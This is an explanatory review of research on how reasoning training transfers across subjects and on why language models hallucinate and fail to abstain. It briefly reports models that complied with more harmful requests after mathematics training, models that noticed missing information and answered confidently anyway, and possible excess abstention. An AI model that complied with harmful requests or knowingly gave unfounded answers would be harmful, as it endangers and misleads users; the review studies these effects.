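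Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that benchmarks with similar labels can draw on different ones. ADeLe supports this view, although it starts from the questions rather than the model. The detailed results for any one benchmark are less certain. For example, GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the gap between 74.2% and 73.5% could easily be chance.

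The experiment also doesn't settle whether models have one ability or many. Zeroing the weights for quantitative reasoning hardly affected a test of arithmetic, so the skill is not stored in one small, separate place, contrary to what a simple version of the many-skills hypothesis might suggest. The skill may depend on parts of the model that many tasks share, or the model may hold several copies of it, so losing one does little harm. The three models are small and date from 2024, before most developers added reasoning training.

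## Training experiments: does practice in one subject improve others?

A training experiment, unlike a comparison of finished models, can distinguish a common ability from broad coaching. The researcher trains one copy of a model on a single subject, leaves another copy alone, and tests both on that subject and on others. The copies start out identical, so any difference between them comes from the extra training. If practice in mathematics also improves science and planning, it must have changed something that those subjects share.

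Small open models trained on mathematics also improve in other reasoning subjects. In the more trustworthy comparisons, their scores in those subjects rise about a third to a half as much as their mathematics scores. Researchers disagree about whether the training creates new abilities or only makes models use their existing ones more reliably.

### The transfer ratio

A simple measure of transfer is

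T = gain on untrained subjects / gain on the trained subject

Suppose mathematics training raises a model's mathematics score from 40% to 60% and its law score from 50% to 55%. The ratio T is the gain in law divided by the gain in mathematics, or 5/20 = 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the law score rose as much as the mathematics score, a ratio of 0 that it did not change, and a negative ratio that it fell.

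The ratio is unreliable when the gain on the trained subject is small. A rise of 1 point in mathematics and 3 in law gives T = 3, but both changes could be chance. Answer format can also inflate the ratio. Models that have had only next-token training often give answers in a form that the marking program can't read. If mathematics training teaches a model to mark its final answer clearly, its law score can rise sharply even though its reasoning about law hasn't improved.

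### Training on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Another attempted the problems itself and was rewarded for correct final answers (reinforcement learning). The average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning.

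The two copies differed far more on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tests from 45.7% to 53.2%, while imitation cut it to 21.1%. Huan and colleagues attribute this difference to how far each method moves the model from its starting point. When they asked each copy for a resignation email, the original model would have ranked only 14 tokens differently in the reinforcement-learning copy's reply, compared with 158 in the imitating copy's, including many uses of "Wait" and "Hmm". On HaluEval, where the model judges whether an answer contains a false statement, the imitating copy scored 2.3%, much worse than guessing, so some of its drop may come from how it formatted its answers.

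Results like these led to the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning.) *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, lists evidence for and against it. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that much of the apparent difference between SFT and RL came from how researchers had set up the comparison.

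One problem was that reinforcement learning typically uses eight attempts at each question, while the imitating model sees one correct answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, equalized the data using Qwen2.5-7B. When the imitating copy had as many attempts to learn from (about 138,000, most of them wrong), it did about as well as the reinforcement-learning copy on subjects outside mathematics. Training on the best mixture of data worked better still, but 90% of that mixture came from the model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the imitating copy was largely learning what that model had already learned.

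The other problem was short training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate 20,480 long mathematics solutions. They found the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues after one pass through the data. Over eight passes, scores in programming and science dipped, then rose well above where they started. Repetition did not simply cause memorisation, since with the number of training steps held equal, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, while one pass over the full set gave 46.8%.

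The table shows the transfer ratio calculated from the scores in these papers. Gains are in percentage points, and "other reasoning" covers subjects such as science, programming and planning.

| Experiment | Training | Gain in mathematics | Gain in other reasoning | T | T without suspect tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, 14B | Reinforcement learning | 26.1 | 20.8 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
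| Huan and colleagues, 14B | Imitation | 22.1 | 15.2 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Hou and colleagues, 7B | Reinforcement learning | 8.2 | 10.0 | 1.22 | 0.33 |
| Ren and colleagues, 14B | Imitation, eight passes | 34.3 | 16.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Ren and colleagues, 8B | Imitation, eight passes | 24.5 | 8.3 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The last column leaves out tests on which the score jumped so far that layout is a likely cause. In the study by Huan and colleagues, this is ACPBench, a planning test, which rose from 10.7% to more than 65% with either method. Their paper gives an average of 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%, which is the figure used here. In the study by Hou and colleagues, three of the twelve general tests account for about 8 of the 10 points gained. On one of these, MMLU-Pro, the untrained model scored 9.2%, about the same as guessing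 among ten options. Some imitating copies scored about 1%, which must be a layout failure, since guessing would score higher.

Removing the largest gains after seeing the results is crude, and some of those gains may be real. But without the suspect tests, three quite different set-ups give ratios between 0.33 and 0.48. The exception is the copy trained briefly by imitation, which barely improved outside mathematics.

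### Training on logic puzzles and number games

Science questions often involve calculation, so better science scores after mathematics training may not show that anything very general has improved. Training on a narrow game is a better test of whether practice improves general reasoning.

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In a two-person example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would then be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. After a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on fewer than 5,000 such puzzles, each with three to seven people, its accuracy on eight-person puzzles rose from 1% to 67%.

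The model also improved by 125% on past AIME papers and by 38% on AMC, another school mathematics competition. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as 125%. During training, the average response grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens, so the model may mainly have learned to work longer and check itself, rather than to reason in a new way. That would still be useful transfer, but the results are limited evidence for Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the model developed abstract problem-solving methods.

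Ren and colleagues used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 29, one answer is 3 × 7 + 8. The game requires trial and error but teaches almost no mathematics. After Qwen3-14B-Base was trained to imitate 20,000 long Countdown solutions, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, on GPQA from 44.1% to 53.0%, and on a programming test from 37.5% to 43.8%. Training it instead on short solutions to real mathematics problems, with the trial and error removed, raised the AIME score to only 17.0%.

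This is some of the best evidence for transfer, because a number game has so little content in common with graduate-level science. The model seems to carry over a procedure of trying something, checking it, and going back if it fails. However, the procedure only helps if the model already knows enough of the subject to use it. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model with weaker mathematics, gained less than a point on either mathematics test from the same Countdown data. Transfer can also be unwanted. After training on long mathematics solutions, models complied with more harmful requests, often justifying this with phrases such as "for educational purposes".

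Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tried to identify which parts of reasoning change with training. They wrote separate questions for calculation, listing all the cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and spotting errors. Reinforcement learning on mathematics changed these five skills fairly evenly, while imitation sharply raised some scores and lowered others. In a model with 4 billion parameters, imitation roughly tripled the score for spotting errors but pushed the scores for listing cases and simulation below their starting levels. Their largest models are the ones that Huan and colleagues trained, so the two papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

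### Some subjects transfer better than others

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found that subjects differ greatly in how much practice in them helps with others. They trained small models with reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions from one of six subjects: mathematics, programming, logic, simulation, tables and science. Practice with tables raised accuracy on simulation questions by 14.6 points, while practice in mathematics raised it by 5.0. Mathematics, the subject developers use most for this kind of training, was among the least transferable. If one ability drove every result, practice in any demanding subject should help the others to a similar degree, so these differences count against that explanation.

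Yang and colleagues also estimated transfer during training. Each subject has its own gradient, g (how quickly the error changes with each weight), and a training step moves the weights a small distance η against it. After a step on subject i, the error L on subject j is approximately

L_j(after) ≈ L_j(before) − η (g_i · g_j)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and practice in one subject reduces errors in the other. If they are at right angles, practice in one has no immediate effect on the other. Choosing subjects partly by this product raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over choosing them only by how fast the model was learning each one.

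This pattern fits Godfrey Thomson's idea, that different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small processes, better than it fits a single ability. But the models had only 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, and some subjects may have transferred poorly because their questions were too easy or too hard for the models to learn from.

Transfer is easier to find within a subject. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters, trained to find counterexamples, also improved on four standard mathematics benchmarks that were not part of the training. The gain came with reinforcement learning, not the imitation stage before it.

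### The Oracle Performance Gap

Most of these experiments also report a score on held-out questions from the subject the model practised. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much such a score reveals. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another, the "oracle", on its test questions, then gave both the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is

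OPG = (oracle's accuracy − ordinary copy's accuracy) / oracle's accuracy

Practising on the actual test questions hardly helped the oracle. For Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the oracle scored 91.87% and the ordinary copy 91.72%, a gap of 0.16% of the oracle's score (0.15/91.87). The gap was about 1% or less on all four main benchmarks, and similarly small for a Llama model.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer measure generalization. The test questions are evidently so similar to the training questions that a model scores about the same whether or not it has seen the test questions before, so a good score does not show that it can handle unfamiliar problems.

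The result is less damning for the model. A student who has properly learned long division wouldn't gain anything from seeing the exam early either. Reinforcement learning is also a poor way to memorise a test, because the model learns only whether its attempt was right and never sees a worked answer. In some cases there was little learning of any kind. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 62.2% to 64.6% after training, whichever questions it practised on.

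Imitation produced much larger gaps, up to 36%, but that comparison is hard to interpret because the procedure seems to have damaged the model. Even after imitating answers to the MATH test itself, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.2%, below its 68.8% with no extra training.

Chen and colleagues looked for weaknesses that the benchmarks miss by training models on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems and testing them on problems increasingly different in wording and topic. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar problems and lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the loss could be due to chance, but the smaller model also showed a steady decline as the problems became less similar.

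Chen and colleagues also rewrote problems to include a false rule. Normally, 12 = 2² × 3 has (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6 divisors. In the rewritten problem, the brackets are added instead, so the answer is (2 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 5. The 7-billion-parameter model often applied the usual rule anyway, and its accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on rewritten ones. The model failed to reason from the information given, but this does not show that reinforcement learning caused the failure, because only trained models were tested this way.

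### When meaningless rewards seem to work

Contamination can make even the spurious rewards that the Olmo 3 team warned about look effective in a training experiment. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so it cannot teach any. But any kind of training can change how a model responds, for example how it lays out an answer or how consistently it gives its most probable one. If the model has memorised the test answers, such a change may be enough to make it produce them.

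Training another copy of the model with random rewards corrects for this. Suppose true rewards raise a mathematics score by 20 points and a law score by 5, while random rewards raise them by 15 and 4. Learning from correct answers then accounts for only 5 points in mathematics and 1 in law. The transfer ratio hardly changes (0.2 instead of 0.25), but the amount of learning is far smaller than it first appeared.

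This matters for the experiments above because most of them start from Qwen models, whose full training data is not public. Xie and colleagues tested their model on AIME exams from 2021 to 2024, which were all online before the model came out, and compared it with an untrained copy rather than a copy trained on random rewards. Chen and colleagues argue that leaked questions cannot explain their results because the trained model did better than the untrained one. But training can also improve recall of leaked questions, so this comparison does not rule them out. Tests written after a model's release, or models with fully public training data, would give stronger evidence.

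### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to produce correct answers they could already produce occasionally, rather than teaching them to solve new problems. Their evidence is pass@k for large k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

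In an invented example, a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems before training. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving the other 40.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5% | 0.6 × 90% = 54% |
| pass@128 | 1 − 0.95¹²⁸ = 99.9% | 60% |

Training has made the model far more useful on a single attempt but has reduced the range of problems it can ever solve.

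Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them as k grew. With 128 attempts at each problem on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems before training than after. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. Six versions of reinforcement learning gave similar results. Imitating a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

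Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, although many attempts make them more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The untrained model had solved six very hard AIME problems, not counting one unclear case, and for five of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test.

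The improvement on eight-person puzzles in *Logic-RL* is not a counterexample either. Each puzzle has 2⁸ = 256 possible answers, so an untrained model would often find the right one by guessing a few hundred times.

A better reply is that the order of practice matters. Reinforcement learning cannot directly teach a solution that the model never finds, but practice on easier problems can first make each step more reliable. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. If practice on one-step problems raises each chance to 90%, the model will solve the five-step problem 59% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) takes this side of the dispute. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their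 result.

Other evidence supports the view that training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as practice on mathematics did. The model is very unlikely to have learned new mathematics from chat. However, training with automatic answer checks brought only limited gains on open-ended requests.

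Even if Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning can still improve general reasoning. A model that reaches the right answer once in 100 attempts, and cannot identify which attempt was right, has not usefully solved the problem, so raising its success rate to 90 in 100 is a large improvement. But if they are right, the range of subjects the model can reason about would come mainly from its earlier training on text, and transfer between subjects would partly reflect a switch to more careful working in every subject rather than growth in a single ability.

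### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

Transfer seems to increase with model size, at least among small models. Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on the same mathematics data. The 14-billion-parameter model improved across subjects, the 8-billion and 4-billion models improved less, and the 1.7-billion model gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. The smallest model kept writing long answers but left out the checking that made them useful. Results from very small models, including those of Yang and colleagues, may therefore understate how much transfer a leading model would show.

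Extending that trend to the largest models is risky. The experiments here stop at 32 billion parameters, and most use 14 billion or fewer. Bigger models have usually also learned more from their earlier training, so size may not be the cause. A leading model may have less to gain, since it already checks its work and lays out answers properly.

Repeating the design with a frontier model would also be difficult. A developer would have to start from a model that had not yet practised reasoning in any subject, train it at great expense on only one, and publish the results. Commercial developers instead train their models on many subjects, and they have a good reason to do so. Yang and colleagues found that practice on a mixture of six subjects produced better results in every subject they tested than practice on any single one. By the time outsiders can test a leading model, it may have practised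 every major subject.

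## Theory: do hallucination, logic errors and mathematical errors share a cause?

Practice in mathematics carries over only partly to other subjects. But a better sense of when not to answer would reduce hallucination, logic errors and mathematical errors alike, because in all three a model gives an answer it has no good grounds for. Declining to answer only removes wrong answers, though. To give right ones, a model needs a source for a missing fact, valid inference for a proof and accurate working for a calculation.

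### Three kinds of error

| Error | Example | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unknowable fact | A model gives 3 July as the birthday of someone whose birthday was not in its training data | Looking the fact up, if anyone has recorded it |
| Invalid step | "All whales are mammals, and some mammals live on land, so some whales live on land" | A proof checker, or careful rechecking |
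| Correct method carried out wrongly | 23 × 17 = 230 + 151 = 381, where 23 × 7 should be 161 and the total 391 | A calculator, a short program or rechecking |

Neither longer reasoning nor a web search fixes all three kinds of error, because longer reasoning cannot produce an unrecorded birthday and a web search will not repair a bad inference. Abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance, can prevent all three, but it leaves the question unanswered. The errors can also occur together, as when a legal memo reasons badly from a court case that does not exist.

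### Writing a statement and judging whether it is valid

The best-known theory of hallucination is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025). It links writing text to the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements to be sorted come from the training data, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as valid when its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors.

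The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of statements it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and the total the training data gives them.

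The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the model can sort wrongly. If it accepts a false statement, it must write that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, but the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the sorting errors. If the model rejects many true statements, it gives each of them very little probability. But a calibrated model must give the statements below the cut-off as much total probability as the training data does, so most of that probability goes to false statements.

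A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The middle term in the theorem's version for questions is therefore 2/364, or about 0.5%. A calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of such statements will answer wrongly at least 19.5% of the time (2 × 10% − 0.5%).

Next-token training pushes δ towards zero, because if the model gives too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, rescaling that probability improves its predictions. Later training can increase δ again, which is why Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system with a database of answers and a calculator, which answered "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use. Other theorists they cite have proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises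 beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or, like the database system, fail to produce the full range of valid text.

The theorem applies the same inequality to every kind of error, including invalid inferences and miscounted letters, but this does not show that the errors have a common cause. A model can sort statements wrongly for quite different reasons. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that was not in its training data, even with written-out reasoning. Letter counting does follow a rule, but some models are badly suited to applying it. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, overcame this problem by spelling the word out letter by letter, and correctly counted one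 D.

### Facts that appear only once

The theory predicts that after next-token training, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays will be at least about the share of those facts in the training data that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, the number of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how many facts the data left out. A calibrated model has learned that text usually answers a birthday question with a date, so it gives a date even for people whose birthdays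 it never saw.

The exact bound is weaker for small datasets. With 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With s = 20%, a million examples and δ = 0, the bound guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With ten billion examples it guarantees about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method does about this well, so the estimate is not far off the best that a calibrated model could achieve.

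These results assume that facts are random and unrelated to one another, and that people ask about them as often as the training data mentions them. They also don't cover why models have often invented references, even though books and articles tend to appear many times in training data, on web pages, CVs and reference lists. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Rarity therefore does not fully explain even factual errors.

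### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give no credit for doing so. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

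Ranking models by accuracy alone can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, 20.8% wrongly and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy o4-mini is the better model, but it made almost four times as many errors. When the researchers instructed both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

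The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The 2025 paper suggests telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

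| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | 0.5 |

At a threshold of 0.9, a model that is 80% confident should abstain, while one that is 95% confident should answer.

Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on four leading models in February 2026, together with a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The instructions gave the rule in an equivalent form, which offers partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. The table shows ordinary accuracy, then the average score when models were offered half credit for abstaining, rescaled so that a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

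| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Penalised score | Penalised score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they looked at the penalised score. This supports the argument about incentives, but neither paper measures how much of the hallucination in released models comes from grading. In its plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but argues that they set the wrong incentives.

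Telling the models the scoring rule was also not enough. When the stated rule was equivalent to deducting 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Either they could not judge their chances of being right well, or earlier training had left them too ready to answer. A new scoring rule would help only if developers also used it in training.

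One practical objection is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a real question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that abstains well under stated rules may still misjudge what an ordinary user wants. Another is that scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstain treats a small slip the same as a dangerous falsehood and gives no credit for hedged answers such as "probably in autumn".

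### How errors build up over many steps

A model has many chances to go wrong in a long proof or calculation. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and a single one ruins the result, the chance that the whole argument is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.00004.

Reasoning models often recheck their work. Without this, the calculation would rule out long reasoning. If rechecking finds and repairs 90% of the wrong steps, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps with no uncorrected errors rises to about 90%. If it repairs only half, the chance is about 61%.

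Rechecking can also do harm. If the model wrongly flags 5% of its correct steps, then in a 100-step argument with one wrong step it will flag about five correct steps along with the wrong one, so it must be good at leaving correct steps unchanged. The same model also makes the errors and checks for them. It may catch a slip in multiplication, since it is unlikely to make the same slip twice, but it will probably miss a mistake that follows from a false rule it has learned, because it will apply the same rule when it checks.

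A proof checker such as Lean avoids this difficulty because it applies fixed rules and does not depend on the model's judgment. It helps even if it checks only finished proofs. If a model has a 37% chance of writing a sound 100-step proof, ten independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one, and the checker identifies any that are sound. Without the checker, the model would have no certain way to choose among the ten. More attempts help only if the model can sometimes find a sound proof.

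### What a proof checker cannot do

A proof checker guarantees that a conclusion follows from the formal assumptions, but not that those assumptions are true. Given "all birds can fly" and "penguins are birds", it will accept a proof that penguins can fly. It also cannot supply facts such as a birthday or the text of a law.

A proof checker also cannot confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. In an earlier example, Oliver has 190 kiwis and gives away 250, which is impossible. Lean's subtraction for the counting numbers stops at zero, so 190 − 250 equals 0. A model that used this subtraction to translate the problem could produce a verified proof that Oliver has no kiwis left. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because every statement follows from them and the checker would accept a valid proof of any statement.

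In mathematics, a person can often deal with this by reading the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than its proof. That is much harder for questions about law or medicine, where people may disagree about what the formal version should be. A checker can therefore eliminate invalid steps and wrong calculations in problems that translate cleanly into formal statements, but it does not correct most factual hallucinations.

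### The case for one advance, and the case against

Calibrated confidence is the most promising candidate for reducing all three kinds of error. A model whose confidence matched its chance of being right could look up facts it was unsure of, recheck doubtful steps, and abstain if neither worked. The theorem partly supports this idea, because a model that cannot tell valid statements from errors is bound to write errors. But the theorem sets only a minimum error rate, and lowering that minimum through better judgement doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

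Calibration alone also achieves little. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. A useful model must also act on its confidence and know enough to be right reasonably often.

Reliable self-checking would help across subjects for a similar reason. Invented facts and arithmetic slips both tend to change from one attempt to the next, so comparing attempts exposes them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. Comparing attempts misses errors that the model makes consistently, such as a widespread misconception. It also discards some right answers, which is why accuracy fell for all four models in the test above.

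Connecting a model to a symbolic logic system offers the strongest guarantees, but for the narrowest range of problems. The model translates a problem into formal language, and a separate program carries out or checks the inferences. This could improve performance in both logic and mathematics, though it would have the same limits as any proof checker.

The main argument against a single remedy is that right answers depend on different things. Zhou and colleagues, who rated what each benchmark question demands, found that knowledge increases with model size, while logic improves when the model writes out its reasoning. Training could therefore improve a model's reasoning without adding to its knowledge. It could even increase hallucination if the training problems always have an answer and the model learns to always give one. Several groups have tested that possibility.

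### Whether reasoning training weakens abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, along with others that it should answer. One example is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Other questions have a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The main measure is recall, the share of questions that call for abstention on which the model abstains.

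Two models with reasoning training abstained 24% less, on average, than the ordinary models they came from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that the training had covered. When the researchers let one of the two, s1.1, reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, while abstention stayed flat or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Model size made almost no difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

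Both of the reasoning models in the main comparison had learned by imitating another model's worked solutions, and imitation can damage other abilities. The Tülu 3 model family provides better evidence about reinforcement learning because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention worsened after the reinforcement learning stage, which used verifiable rewards. A small language model judged all the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which is enough to detect a large drop but leaves small differences uncertain.

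In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, then gave them questions with no answer. In every prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The rate fell because every training problem had an answer, so the model was never rewarded for admitting ignorance.

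More recent models show the same weakness. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was larger in the reasoning versions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models also tended to write more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the 83 people in a companion experiment spent about the same time on both. But the people had an easier task, because they first had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", which alerted them that a question might have no definite answer.

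Apart from the mixed results for o1, this evidence on reasoning training comes from open models, most of them small. It shows that training for right answers can raise mathematical accuracy and hallucination at the same time. Reasoning training may not have this effect on leading models, whose developers can also reward abstention.

### Models often notice the problem and answer anyway

A model might answer an unanswerable question because it fails to detect the flaw, or because it detects the flaw and answers anyway. The second seems to be common. In the reasoning that Tsvilodub and colleagues examined, models mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of the text and then kept going, sometimes by assuming a typical value for the missing number. Kirichenko and colleagues also found models that expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

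Measurements inside the models support this. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) used a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, and found that the signal for a missing premise survived when training changed the model's behaviour. Ten further training steps, in which the model learned from its own outputs, restored abstention.

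This is encouraging for a joint remedy, because changing how a model uses a signal it already has should be easier than teaching it a new ability. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for answering those with "I don't know". The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
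|---|---|---|
| Abstains on unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy on AMC 2023 | 57% | 50% |

Training only on mathematics greatly changed how the model responded to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. This is a striking case of transfer, but the experiment included no answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics would have scored 100% on the unanswerable ones. The lower accuracy on two of the mathematics tests is consistent with some excess caution. The smallest model hardly changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and needed 30%.

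Tsvilodub and colleagues added a reward for stopping promptly. Their formula is

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences of reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model notices the gap at sentence 10, writes 40 sentences and then abstains, it earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns about 0.92. Across four models the method improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A simpler reward that only checked for correctness also improved abstention, with a loss of about 2 points. Including unanswerable questions in training therefore seems to matter most, and the extra term mainly saves text.

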